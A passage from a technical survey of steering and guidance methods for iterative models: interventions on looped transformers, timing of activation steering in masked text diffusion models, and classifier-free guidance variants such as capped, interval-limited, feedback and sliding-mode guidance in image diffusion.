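Wang and Reid tested one pretrained checkpoint each of Ouro and Huginn, which differ in whether they inject the input, where training scored their predictions, how many layers they loop, parameter count and training method. The difference in their responses therefore can't be attributed to any one of these features. The pattern held when Wang and Reid repeated the tests on a version of Ouro with further training on reasoning. Clamping three loops flipped 35% of answers, compared with 17%, 28% and 26% for clamping one. But this model descends from the same Ouro checkpoint, so the repeat shows that the result survives fine-tuning, but not that it holds for other looped models.

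Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, offer a broader comparison of how states develop without intervention. They ran four models for 128 passes and measured how far each layer's state was from its final value. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that its developers had converted into a looped model all settled quickly. In these three models, each layer in the loop reached its own fixed point, so the state repeated the same cycle at every pass. The 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro kept drifting.

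Further tests used small models with random weights to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Every configuration without input injection was unstable. Injection made most configurations settle, but not those with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers, which rescale activations.

Part of the explanation lies in a simple form of the update:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + R

Here x is the state, e is the encoded input and R is everything nonlinear. Without injection, A copies the old state forward, so the multiplier is 1. The usual injection layer mixes state and input through a weight matrix, and its standard starting values make the multipliers smaller than 1. In the looped Llama, the largest multiplier after training was 0.48. If the linear part acted alone, a push would in the long run shrink by about half at every pass, and about 5% of it would remain after four passes.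 This estimate leaves out R, and the equation does not strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise their states.

These results support contraction as the reason early edits fade in Huginn, but only indirectly, because Blayney and colleagues observed undisturbed runs settling and did not perturb any. Ouro needs a different explanation because its state does not settle, yet later loops still undo edits made in loop 2. A model can therefore re-derive its original answer without converging to a fixed point.

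Huang and colleagues found that within one text, Huginn's tokens settle after different numbers of passes, and not always in reading order. An edit at a fixed pass may therefore come early for one token and late for another.

### Controllers that work for a few loops

Clamps impose a concept from outside. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, instead trained a small map that changes the state before a loop, so that the loop itself carries out a different operation. Their main model is a two-layer transformer that runs six times. Its input lists the arrows of a graph with ten nodes, a starting node and a request to follow eight arrows. After the sixth loop, Wu and colleagues applied a map J to the vector of each token separately and ran the frozen layers once more:

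h(next) = F(J(h))

One version of J learned to make this extra loop advance one node, and it succeeded on new graphs in 99.6% of cases. Another learned to make the loop advance two nodes and succeeded in 98.2%. J cannot combine information from different tokens, so F still had to look up the next node in the graph. J works largely by changing where attention reads. When Wu and colleagues copied only the attention patterns of one layer from a two-node run into a one-node run, the share of two-node answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%, averaged over three models.

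Each map was trained for one extra loop and then tested for reuse. Applying the one-node map before each of two loops reached the node two steps ahead in 93.6% of cases, compared with 48.3% when the map was applied only before the first. The 48.3% may reflect what the layers do on their own rather than a lasting effect of the first application, because the first extra loop advanced by one node in 48.2% of cases even without a map.

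The 93.6% also belongs to one of five trained models. The others had the same design but different random starting weights:

| Model | One-node map twice | Two-node map twice |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 6 | 93.6% | 68.0% |
| Seed 4 | 83.2% | 28.8% |
| Seed 3 | 22.8% | 97.8% |
| Seed 7 | 19.8% | 91.7% |
| Seed 5 | 17.7% | 84.6% |

The two-node map could be reused most reliably in the last three models, which usually advanced by two nodes per loop during their normal computation. A controller seems to last longest when it selects an operation that the model already performs.

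Five pairs of models that differed only in their training signal provide a control that the comparison of Ouro with Huginn lacks. One model in each pair learned from the final answer alone, while the other also had to name the correct node after every loop. With a map, the models trained step by step advanced by one node in 100% of cases but by two in only 13.2%. For the models trained on the final answer alone, the rates were 66.5% and 50.5%. Training can therefore determine which interventions work even when the architecture is the same.

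Accuracy fell quickly with reuse over more loops. On another set of graphs, the first model's accuracy at the third call was 56.3% with the one-node map and 23.6% with the two-node map. By the eighth call, repetition no longer had any advantage. Sequences that mixed the two maps scored 10.1%, about the same as guessing among ten nodes, while the model scored 16.2% on the same targets with no map, because a long walk sometimes returns to an earlier node.

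A map trained for repeated use can still fail when it is applied over more loops than in training. Using twelve models on eight-node graphs, Wu and colleagues trained a map to act before every loop on the states that the steered run produced. Accuracy was 97.4% over loops 9 to 16, the later part of the training range, but fell to 35.1% over loops 17 to 32. Each application changes the state that the next one receives, and the map works only as long as those states resemble the ones it was trained on.

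Repeated steering can be reliable within its training range. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro to answer who holds a letter after a number of people have passed it on, then trained a map to steer the model before loops 2, 3 and 4. On requests for eight transfers, the steered model got 251 of 256 right and the unsteered model got none right. Copying the attention patterns of 16 attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) from the steered run into the unsteered run, in loop 4 alone, gave 248 correct answers. But those patterns already contained the result of steering the earlier loops, so this single edit depended on the repeated steering in the other run.

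### Running more loops than in training

Extra passes give a model more time to undo an edit, but they can also change its answer when nobody has intervened. Huang and colleagues trained one model with exactly five passes, and running it for 64 raised perplexity by more than 25%. When they sent gradients through only the last two passes during training, the increase was at most 2%. *dLoop* (2026) describes a text diffusion model with a looped core, trained with up to three extra loops. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 78.1% with four extra loops and 78.4% with five, close to the result with three.

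Extra passes can improve a model's answers up to a point and then make them worse. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to follow chains of facts. Additional passes let the models solve longer chains than they had seen in training. As the passes continued, the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grew to a peak and then shrank, an effect known as overthinking. The lead shrank more slowly in a model trained with varying numbers of passes. Injecting the input at every pass had prevented overthinking in earlier work but did not solve the problem here.

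A looped model can settle on a stable answer that is wrong. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) found that looped models with similar accuracy on familiar lengths of binary addition differed widely on longer sums. Training with a random number of passes made the results more consistent, both between training runs and when the number of passes changed after training. In some cases, however, this training stabilised a computation that still gave wrong answers on longer inputs. More passes would not correct such a model, and if its dynamics also contract, the extra passes would tend to erase a correction that someone made early on.

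Some tasks require the state to keep changing. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that a fixed rule updates at every step, and argues that a model simulating one should not aim for a fixed point. Contraction can still be useful on such tasks. In the paper's comparison, the model that contracted fastest used a stabilising method borrowed from fixed-point networks, and it stayed correct to depth 60 in every training run.

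## At which denoising steps does steering a text diffusion model work?

Each denoising step in a masked text diffusion model makes some tokens permanent, whereas a looped transformer replaces its whole state at every pass. The best time to steer a diffusion model therefore depends on when an attribute such as topic or sentiment emerges, which varies by model and attribute.

### How masked diffusion writes a text

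Generation starts from a row of mask tokens, which are placeholders for text not yet generated. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible token at every masked position in parallel. The sampler, which turns these probabilities into text, fixes some of the top predictions and masks the other positions again. At the next step, the model receives the prompt, the fixed tokens and the remaining masks.

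*Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026) divides the sampler's choice into which tokens to fix and how many to fix per step. A standard sampler fixes the predictions with the highest probability and follows a preset schedule for how many to fix. If it fixes one token per step, a text of 60 tokens takes 60 steps.

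Standard samplers never revise a token once they fix it, although some newer samplers can. Each step computes new predictions for all other positions, so steering the activations at one step has a lasting effect only through the tokens fixed at that step. If the sampler fixes one token per step, steering at a single step directly changes at most one token. Any further effect depends on how that token influences later predictions.

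### When attributes form

Zhou and colleagues recorded activations during unsteered generation to find out when attributes form. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoder for MDLM, a model whose activation vectors hold 768 numbers, has 12,288 features and uses 32 at a time. Many features are easy to interpret, such as an MDLM topic feature that favours tokens like "midfield", "winger" and "Trafford".

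To choose the features for each attribute, they compared activations on sports and business articles, on positive and negative film reviews, and on formal and informal writing. They then generated 5,000 texts per model and tracked the 20 most distinctive features at every step. Because most of these texts were not about sports, for example, they kept only the ones that a separate classifier confidently assigned to the attribute, which for topic was 7–18% of the texts. Finally, they split the run into equal blocks and measured how much the features grew in each:

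share of block b = (growth in block b) / (total growth over all blocks)

Any decrease counts as zero. These shares form the attribute's commitment profile.

The four models differ widely in when topic, sentiment and style develop during a run. MDLM and SEDD are small models with the same architecture and training data but different training objectives. At MDLM's deepest measured layer, topic reached half of its final strength by step 22 of 1,024 (2% of the run), while sentiment took until step 232 (23%). The first eighth of the run accounted for 71% of topic growth in MDLM and 75% in SEDD. In LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, that first eighth accounted for about 72% of sentiment growth but only 27–35% of the growth in topic and style. In DREAM, which its developers adapted from a token-by-token model, all growth occurred in the last quarter of the run.

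Topic can form early in MDLM because the model represents it before the relevant tokens exist. Early in the run, the topic features were more active at masked positions than at positions where the token was already fixed. Sentiment features in the shallowest layer studied instead responded mainly to fixed tokens.

A profile shows when features grow in runs without steering, so it is only indirect evidence of when steering would work. In DREAM, for example, if the sampler fixes tokens at an even rate, three quarters of the text is already final before the features begin to grow, and that text presumably has a topic. The late growth may therefore reflect how DREAM's activations change near the end of a run more than when the topic is settled.

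### How to divide a limited budget

Zhou and colleagues use a small optimisation problem to explain why timing should matter. Suppose a push of strength α(t) at step t moves the attribute by α(t)·s(t), where s(t) is the sensitivity of that step. The aim is to achieve a total shift E with as little disturbance as possible. Disturbance is the squared total introduced earlier, in which c(t) is the cost of pushing at step t:

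minimise ½·Σ c(t)·α(t)², subject to Σ α(t)·s(t) ≥ E

Raising α(t) slightly adds disturbance at a rate of c(t)·α(t) and shift at a rate of s(t), so each extra unit of shift costs c(t)·α(t)/s(t). At the optimum this price is the same at every step where a push has any effect. Otherwise, moving some of the push from an expensive step to a cheap one would reduce the total. Calling the common price λ gives

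α(t) = λ·s(t)/c(t), with λ = E / Σ (s(t)²/c(t))

The best schedule therefore pushes hardest where the attribute is sensitive and the output is not. For the same total disturbance, the shift it achieves exceeds that of a constant push by a factor ρ, where

ρ² = (Σ s²/c)·(Σ c) / (Σ s)²

With four steps, equal costs of 1 and sensitivities of 3, 1, 1 and 1, ρ² = 12·4/36 = 1.33. A constant push of 1 shifts the attribute by 6, while the best schedule, with strengths of about 1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58, shifts it by 6.93. If only the first step has an effect, with sensitivities of 1, 0, 0 and 0, then ρ² = 4. Putting the whole budget into that step gives a push of strength 2, which moves the attribute twice as far as the constant push.

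Concentrating the budget on one step does not always produce a larger shift than spreading it evenly. In the first example, a single push of 2 at the most sensitive step produces a shift of 6, the same as the constant push, even though that step is three times as sensitive as any other.

The theorem assumes that pushes are small enough for the gain to be linear and the disturbance quadratic, and that no push moves the attribute backwards. It also assumes that the total gain is the sum of the gains from separate steps. This last assumption can fail with large pushes, because a token fixed under early steering may make later steering redundant. Low disturbance is also not the same as high quality.

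Both s and c are hard to measure in practice, so Zhou and colleagues use the commitment profile instead. Each block's weight is its growth divided by the largest growth in any block. This schedule matches the optimum if growth is proportional to sensitivity and costs are nearly equal across steps. Zhou and colleagues call these conditions plausible but did not verify them. If an attribute were most sensitive in the blocks where its features grew least, the schedule would do worse than a constant push. The schedule is also open-loop, because its weights come from earlier runs.

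### Constant, interval and adaptive steering compared

Zhou and colleagues compared this adaptive schedule with two that applied a constant push, one at every step and the other only within the shortest interval that contained at least 80% of the growth. For each schedule, they tried strengths from 1 to 20. Among the strengths that kept quality above a limit, they chose the one that gave the highest classifier confidence that the text had the target attribute. They measured quality by the text's perplexity under a separate language model, where lower is better. Heavily steered LLaDA writes repetitive text with misleadingly low perplexity, so for that model they used a fluency score from 1 to 5, where higher is better.

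The table gives confidence followed by quality, averaged over topic, sentiment and style.

| Model (quality measure) | Unsteered | Constant | Interval | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM (perplexity) | 34.2%, 46.0 | 89.5%, 86.3 | 89.6%, 88.5 | 89.1%, 59.7 |
| SEDD (perplexity) | 33.4%, 48.1 | 97.7%, 83.8 | 96.5%, 67.7 | 89.1%, 48.9 |
| DREAM (perplexity) | 30.8%, 8.6 | 99.5%, 35.8 | 99.2%, 26.7 | 98.8%, 20.8 |
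| LLaDA (fluency) | 35.1%, 3.56 | 95.0%, 2.56 | 91.6%, 2.64 | 84.8%, 2.97 |

Adaptive steering has the clearest advantage on MDLM, where it gave almost the same control as a constant push with about a third of the increase in perplexity. On SEDD and LLaDA, it gave less control but better quality. For sentiment on SEDD, confidence was 76.7% with the adaptive schedule and 97.2% with a constant push. A stronger push might have recovered some control on LLaDA, where the adaptive schedule's best setting for both sentiment and style was a strength of 20, the highest tested.

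The selection rule also makes the other schedules look worse than they need to, because it trades a lot of quality for a tiny gain in confidence. When MDLM was steered for topic, the interval schedule reached 100.0% confidence at strength 20 with a perplexity of 99.3, just under the limit of 100. The adaptive schedule reached 99.9% with a perplexity of 54.5.

Comparisons at matched points avoid this problem. At equal confidence, adaptive steering had better quality than constant steering in 82.2% of comparisons and better quality than interval steering in 71.5%. But at equal quality, it had higher confidence than constant steering in only 46.7%, so the evidence that adaptive steering is better depends on which quantity is held equal. Zhou and colleagues also report equal or better quality in 97.5% of comparisons at the same nominal strength. This is weak evidence about timing, because the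 adaptive weights never exceed 1, so the adaptive schedule applies less steering in total.

A more specific test is whether attributes with concentrated growth benefit most. Zhou and colleagues measure concentration by η, the number of blocks times the sum of the squared shares. If the shares equal the true sensitivities and costs are constant, η equals ρ². In three of the four models (MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA), the three attributes ranked in the same order by η as by quality gain. The probability of a match this good across all four models by chance is about 0.007.

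But on MDLM, the match between concentration (η) and gain holds for perplexity and not for fluency, where style gained most despite its middling η. Concentration also does not predict the gain across models. DREAM's sentiment profile is more concentrated than MDLM's (η of 4.72 versus 1.44), yet adaptive steering improved perplexity by 6% on DREAM and 29% on MDLM.

On DREAM, the steering direction mattered more than the timing. A plain contrastive vector, applied at every step without an autoencoder, gave 95.5% confidence with a perplexity of 12.2 and a fluency of 2.96. The adaptive schedule with autoencoder features gave 98.8% confidence, but with a perplexity of 20.8 and a fluency of 2.21. For topic, all three autoencoder schedules lowered fluency to between 1.00 and 1.19, where 1 means incoherent text. DREAM's high confidence scores for topic therefore reflect the presence of sports words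 rather than usable text about sports.

### Does steering have to continue throughout the run?

Zhou and colleagues describe earlier methods for text diffusion as applying the same intervention at every step. These methods include DLM-Scope, which also steers through sparse-autoencoder features, and ILRR, which steers towards a reference text. This description fits ILRR's experiments on LLaDA but not those on MDLM.

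Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, start from a text that already has the desired attribute. At each steered step they mask it to the same degree as the unfinished output, pass both through the model, and average the activations over neighbouring tokens so that general meaning counts for more than exact wording. They then move the output's activations towards the reference:

h ← h + α·(A(h_ref) − A(h))

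Here A is the averaging operation, h is the output's activations, and h_ref is the reference's activations. The push shrinks as the two averages get closer, whereas a fixed steering vector stays the same size, so repeating the push is less likely to move the state far past its target.

Avrahami and Nachmani steered LLaDA at all 50 denoising steps. Their strongest setting made 100% of texts positive when the target was positive sentiment, and 71.2% toxic when the target was toxicity, which was deliberately hard because the model rarely writes toxic text. The best competing methods, which choose among candidate outputs, reached 69.4% and 9.0% with similar compute. They steered MDLM at only 900 of 2,048 steps for short texts and 900 of 1,024 for long ones. Positive sentiment in the short texts still rose to 65.2%, compared with 37.4% for the best competitor.

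These comparisons do not isolate the schedule, but Avrahami and Nachmani also restricted positive-sentiment steering on LLaDA to different stages of the run. Steering had some effect at every stage, but was clearly stronger early than late. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that sentiment features in LLaDA grow mainly in the first eighth of the run. Aigueperse and colleagues report that an earlier study of activation steering by Shnaidman and colleagues also found steering most effective in the early steps.

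Factual errors call for a different approach, because the right correction depends on the claim the model is about to generate. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback from each step's predictions to set both the direction and the strength of steering at the next step. It encodes the prompt together with the complete draft that the model predicted at the previous step, including the tokens that the sampler masked again. A trained module combines this encoding with the current activations to produce a new push. A second module, the gate, sets the strength between 0 and 1 from the step number and the uncertainty of the previous predictions. The first step is not steered because there is no earlier draft.

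Zhang and colleagues trained these modules on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on 122 held-out questions. Replacing the gate with a constant strength removed the benefit in open-ended answers:

| Share of answers judged truthful | LLaDA | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.18% | 49.18% |
| Constant strength | 45.90% | 47.57% |
| Learned gate | 57.37% | 58.19% |

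On LLaDA, these percentages correspond to 60 truthful answers without steering, 56 with constant steering and 70 with the gate. The drop of four with constant steering could easily be chance. The difference of 14 between the gate and constant steering is better evidence that the gate helps, though the test set is small. Constant steering did help on multiple-choice questions, where LLaDA preferred a true answer 40.98% of the time, compared with 22.13% without steering and 43.44% with the gate. The damage was therefore specific to writing whole answers, where every fixed token affects the rest.

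Zhang and colleagues do not give the gated and constant versions the same total dose, so constant steering may have failed because it was too strong rather than because its strength was constant. Another of their ablations shows that strength matters a lot. Truthful answers on LLaDA fell to 11.47% when they kept the gate but trained the modules without a penalty on large pushes.

In the one plotted example, the gate's strength fluctuates but generally declines over the run. The sampler in these experiments completes the text in blocks of four tokens, so early steps settle the beginning of the answer, whereas early steps in a sampler that can fix tokens anywhere may settle scattered words that shape the whole text.

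### Control over which tokens become permanent

Since an activation push lasts only through the tokens that the sampler fixes, another way to steer is to change the sampler's choice and leave the activations alone. Aigueperse and colleagues fill every masked position with the model's current prediction and have a classifier score the complete draft for the target attribute. They then delete one predicted token at a time and record how far the score drops. The sampler ranks each token by a mixture of the model's confidence and this drop:

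rank score = λ·(confidence) + (1 − λ)·(contribution to the target)

The contribution is rescaled to between 0 and 1 within each step, and λ = 1 gives the standard sampler. Lowering λ to 0.5 raised LLaDA's average sentiment score from 0.35 to 0.63, without activation steering and with the same 60 steps. DREAM's score rose from 0.30 to 0.71, while its perplexity increased from 7.0 to 8.0. A random order changed the score far less and increased perplexity more, so abandoning the usual order does not fully explain the gain.

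The method also works for goals that have no single steering direction. When the classifier measured whether a dialogue supported its summary, the average score on LLaDA rose from 0.31 to 0.54, while perplexity rose from about 22.5 to 26.6. However, scoring so many deletions made generation take 48.9% longer in one benchmark.

This repeated intervention acts at every step, but its effects build up differently from those of a repeated push. Each choice permanently fixes a token, and the next score depends on that token. Aigueperse and colleagues did not restrict the method to part of the run, so their results do not show whether the early choices matter most.

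The number of tokens fixed per step can also depend on the draft. In a second method, the sampler fixes one to three tokens based on the target score, the model's confidence or both. Aigueperse and colleagues compared this method with a random schedule that used the same average number of steps. On LLaDA with a steering vector, choosing the number of tokens by target score raised the sentiment score by 0.07 and perplexity by 4.2, while choosing it by confidence lowered both by the same amounts.

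Steering for a given number of steps also covers more text when the sampler fixes more tokens per step. Five steered steps cover five tokens at one token per step and 15 at three.

### When one early burst is enough

The allocation problem gives a simple test for steering at only k of T steps. With equal costs and the same total disturbance, a burst can be √(T/k) times as strong as a constant push over the whole run. If the burst covers a share p of the total sensitivity, then

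shift from the burst / shift from a constant push = p·√(T/k)

The burst is the better choice when this ratio exceeds 1. The ratios in the next table are rough predictions, not experimental results, because they use the growth shares that Zhou and colleagues measured at each model's deepest layer as a proxy for sensitivity.

| Steps steered | Share of steps | Share of growth | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
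| MDLM topic, first 22 steps | 2% | 50% | 3.4 |
| MDLM topic, first eighth | 12.5% | 71% | 2.0 |
| MDLM sentiment, first 232 steps | 23% | 50% | 1.05 |
| LLaDA sentiment, first eighth | 12.5% | 72% | 2.0 |
| LLaDA topic or style, first eighth | 12.5% | 27–35% | 0.8–1.0 |
| DREAM, first three quarters | 75% | 0% | 0 |
| DREAM, last quarter | 25% | 100% | 2.0 |

An early burst of steering should be enough to control topic in MDLM and sentiment in LLaDA. It has almost no advantage over constant steering for sentiment in MDLM, and none for topic and style in LLaDA. The shortest burst in the table would need pushes 6.8 times as strong as the constant ones, which may be too strong for the quadratic estimate of the disturbance to hold. If so, steering for longer at a lower strength would be safer, even though the formula favours the short burst.

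On DREAM, an early burst should miss the relevant steps entirely. The interval results support the idea that these steps come late. Restricting steering to an interval within the last quarter gave 99.2% confidence, almost as high as steering throughout, though with the poor fluency described above. Zhou and colleagues did not test an early burst on DREAM, so the prediction that it would fail is based only on the commitment profile.

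A single burst is also poorly suited to steering several attributes at once. In MDLM, a burst timed for topic would end long before sentiment was half formed. The two also need different strengths, since under constant steering topic reached the same level of control as sentiment with a sixth of the strength. When Zhou and colleagues gave each attribute its own time profile on MDLM, average confidence across combinations of attributes rose from 75.8% to 78.0%, and perplexity fell from 85.5 to 70.7. On DREAM, where the attributes form at nearly the same time, separate profiles barely improved control, and fluency fell from 1.69 to 1.34.

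## Why can guidance at every step overshoot in image and video generation?

Image and video generators usually update the whole sample at every denoising step, so no part of it becomes permanent before the end. Most of them also rely on a repeated intervention called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the model makes two predictions from the same noisy sample, one with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler extrapolates along the difference:

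v = v_u + w·(v_c − v_u)

Here v_u is the prediction without the prompt, v_c is the prediction with it, and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the sampler follows the prompted prediction. Users usually set w higher, because that prediction alone tends to give vague images. Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, attribute this to the model seeing far fewer training examples of any one prompt than of images in general, which leaves its prompted prediction too close to the unprompted one. A larger w makes images match the prompt better, but also makes them more alike and can oversaturate their colours.

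### One guided step

Peng and Ma (2026), in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, explain these side effects for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. A flow-matching model learns to move samples from noise at time t = 0 to data at t = 1. Its prediction at a point x is a velocity v, which implies an estimate of where the sample will end up:

m = x + (1 − t)·v

Guidance extrapolates these estimated end points in the same way as the velocities, so m = m_u + w·(m_c − m_u).

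The test case has eight small clusters of points, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a prompt that names one cluster. At t = 0 the sample is pure noise, so it gives no information about which cluster it will end in. The best estimate of its endpoint without the prompt is therefore the average of all the clusters, which is the centre of the circle. The best estimate with the prompt is the named cluster, at distance 1. With w = 3, the guided estimate is 0 + 3·(1 − 0) = 3, so the first step aims at a point three times as far from the centre as the cluster. If the sample starts at the centre and the run has 50 steps, the first step moves it 0.06 towards the cluster instead of 0.02.

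The samples do not end up at distance 3. As a sample approaches a cluster, its destination becomes clear even without the prompt, so the gap between the two estimates closes and the push weakens. The flow also contracts, and Peng and Ma's formula for the prompted velocity implies that a displacement from the normal path shrinks in proportion to the spread of the samples, which falls from 1 at the start to 0.03 at the end. The displacement from an early push therefore shrinks to 3% of its original size but stays equally large relative to the spread. In the experiment, the average sample landed 0.041 from the cluster's centre, or about 1.4 of the cluster's standard deviations.

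### Why strong guidance displaces and narrows the samples

If the predictions are exact, each velocity has the form

v = x/t + ((1 − t)/t)·∇log p(x)

where p(x) is the density of noisy samples at time t and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. Subtracting the unprompted velocity from the prompted one cancels x/t and leaves the gradient of the log of p(x given c)/p(x), where c is the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals p(c given x)/p(c). Since p(c) does not depend on x,

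v_c − v_u = ((1 − t)/t)·∇log p(c given x)

Guidance therefore moves the sample in the direction that most increases the probability that the prompt describes it. This explains why guidance works, but that probability can keep rising where there are no data. A point far outside the circle, beyond the named cluster, is even less likely to belong to any other cluster than a point inside the named one, so guidance keeps pushing the sample outward after it has passed its target.

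Loss of diversity has a related cause. Guidance changes the rate at which neighbouring samples spread apart by

(w − 1)·(t/(1 − t)³)·(V_c − V_u)

where V_c and V_u are the total variances of the possible end points, with and without the prompt. A prompt usually narrows the possibilities, so V_c is smaller than V_u, the rate is negative, and neighbouring samples converge.

Peng and Ma drew 200,000 samples for each setting. They computed both predictions exactly, so errors in a trained network cannot explain the results. The last column adds a cap on guidance, described below.

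| Prompt names | Measure | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 3, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | Distance of average sample from target | 0.00005 | 0.041 | 0.008 |
| One cluster | Variance relative to target | 0.571 | 0.135 | 0.348 |
| Two clusters, weighted 68:32 | Share in each (%) | 68, 32 | 83, 17 | 72, 28 |
| Three equal clusters | Share in each (%) | 33, 34, 33 | 16, 69, 16 | 29, 41, 29 |

The variance is below 1 even at w = 1 because the sampler takes only 50 steps, so the effect of strong guidance is the fall from 0.571 to 0.135. With several clusters, guidance also changes how often each appears, favouring the heavier of two and the middle of three, where the probability of satisfying the prompt is highest. A user who asked for any of the three would get the middle one more than two thirds of the time.

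### A cap on the extrapolation

Peng and Ma's remedy keeps the direction of the push and limits its length. At each step, the sampler uses the largest scale between 1 and w that satisfies

‖guided end point‖ ≤ Γ·‖prompted end point‖

With Γ = 1.1, the target of the first step in the example is 1.1 instead of 3. Later, when the two predictions are nearly equal, the full scale meets the condition, so the cap has no effect. Capping the scale this way is feedback control because the effective scale depends on the current sample. It requires no extra predictions.

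The cap helps most when the guidance scale, w, is too high. Peng and Ma tested it on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). At w = 2.5 and the larger of two computing budgets, the cap lowered FID from 6.52 to 4.11. Reducing w to 1.5 without a cap lowered FID further, to 2.39, and adding the cap at that scale improved it only to 2.10.

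The result was more favourable on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open text-to-image model. At w = 9, the capped version scored 0.83 on ImageReward, a learned measure of human preference. The uncapped version scored −0.03 at that scale and at most 0.71 across the four scales tested. A preset schedule that slowly raised the scale during the run gave an FID of 40.5 at w = 9, barely better than the 40.8 for a constant scale and much worse than the 25.6 with the cap.

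The guarantee covers the estimated end point at each step, not the finished image. It also depends on the coordinates, because the cap is based on distance from the origin of the model's internal image space. Shifting that origin would change which pushes the cap allows.

### Guidance in a limited interval

A simpler way to reduce the side effects is to guide only some of the steps. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality in Diffusion Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2024) showed that this works by switching guidance on only between two noise levels in the middle of the run. According to Koulischer and colleagues, early guidance reduces diversity by driving samples towards a few layouts typical of the prompt, while late guidance is largely unnecessary because the two predictions have converged.

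Koulischer and colleagues later repeated the comparison on EDM2-XS, a small ImageNet model, tuning each method separately. With a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, limited-interval guidance reached a better FID than constant guidance (3.59 versus 5.00). Its best scale was also higher, at 2.8 within the interval compared with 1.4 for constant guidance.

They also found that late guidance was harmful, not just unnecessary, especially as measured by FD-DINOv2, a metric similar to FID that agrees better with human judgements. Peng and Ma's cap would not prevent this harm, because it restores the full guidance scale towards the end of sampling.

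The best interval depends on which measure the user wants to optimise. For FID, it ran from a noise level of 1.6 down to 0.15. For FD-DINOv2, it started earlier in the run, at 6.8, and ended at 0.48. Limited-interval guidance is open-loop, so someone has to find these limits by trial for each model, sampler and measure.

### Feedback Guidance

Koulischer and colleagues' own method, Feedback Guidance, sets the scale from an estimate of how well the current sample already matches the prompt. It assumes that the model has learned a mixture of the right distribution for the prompt and the general distribution of images:

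learned p(x given c) = π·(true p(x given c)) + (1 − π)·p(x)

The sampler should then subtract the unwanted share, 1 − π, of the general distribution. Writing R for the ratio of the learned p(x given c) to p(x), and taking the gradient of the log of what remains, gives ordinary guidance with a variable scale:

w = R/(R − (1 − π))

With π = 0.85, the value used for text prompts, the scale is 1.18 at R = 1, 2 at R = 0.3 and 3 at R = 0.225. It rises without limit as R falls toward 0.15, so the algorithm sets a maximum.

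To estimate R, the sampler starts from R = 1 and checks after each step whether the new sample landed closer to the prompted or the unprompted prediction:

log R(new) = log R(old) − (τ/2σ²)·(‖x − μ_c‖² − ‖x − μ_u‖²) − δ

Here x is the new sample, μ_c and μ_u are the two predictions for it, σ² is the variance of the noise at that step, and τ sets the weight of the comparison. A sample closer to μ_c raises R and lowers the scale for the next step.

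This estimate is biased upward because the sampler has just moved the sample towards the prompted prediction. Koulischer and colleagues therefore subtract a constant δ at every step, which lowers R until guidance switches on. They derive δ from the time at which the user wants the scale to reach 3. The scale in Feedback Guidance thus depends partly on a time chosen in advance, although the measurements make it differ between samples.

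| Guidance on EDM2-XS | FID, fresh noise | FID, no fresh noise | FD-DINOv2, fresh noise | FD-DINOv2, no fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, constant scale | 5.00 | 2.97 | 100.2 | 88.4 |
| Limited interval | 3.59 | 2.31 | 88.5 | 77.1 |
| Feedback | 3.76 | 2.50 | 89.0 | 75.6 |
| Feedback and limited interval | 3.62 | 2.45 | 87.9 | 74.6 |

Feedback clearly beats a constant scale, but a well-chosen interval does about as well without measuring anything. The advantage of feedback may be greater when prompts vary in difficulty. On Stable Diffusion 2, with 60 prompts in four levels of difficulty, the average scale was higher for difficult prompts than for prompts the model had probably memorised, such as "The Starry Night by Van Gogh". Koulischer and colleagues did not measure whether this improved the images. They also consider the mixture assumption a convenient simplification that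 is unlikely to closely match the errors of trained models.

### Sliding-mode control

In *CFG-Ctrl*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the gap e = v_c − v_u as an error signal. They call ordinary guidance proportional feedback (the P in PID control) because each push is w times the measured gap. Koulischer and colleagues call it open-loop because w does not depend on the sample. By the definition used here, ordinary guidance is a borderline case, like a clamp.

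The gap between the model's predictions with and without the prompt is an ambiguous error signal. It can be zero either because the sample already matches the prompt or because the model is ignoring the prompt.

Wang and colleagues argue that at high scales the gap may oscillate or grow instead of shrinking steadily. Sliding-mode control counters this by choosing a desired relationship between an error and its rate of change, called the sliding surface, and switching the sign of a correction according to which side of the surface the system is on. Their surface is ė + λe = 0, on which the gap e decays exponentially (ė is its rate of change). The algorithm computes, for each component of the gap,

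s = (e_now − e_previous) + λ·e_previous

e_corrected = e_now − k·sign(s)

The sampler then moves along v_u + w·e_corrected and keeps e_corrected as the next step's e_previous.

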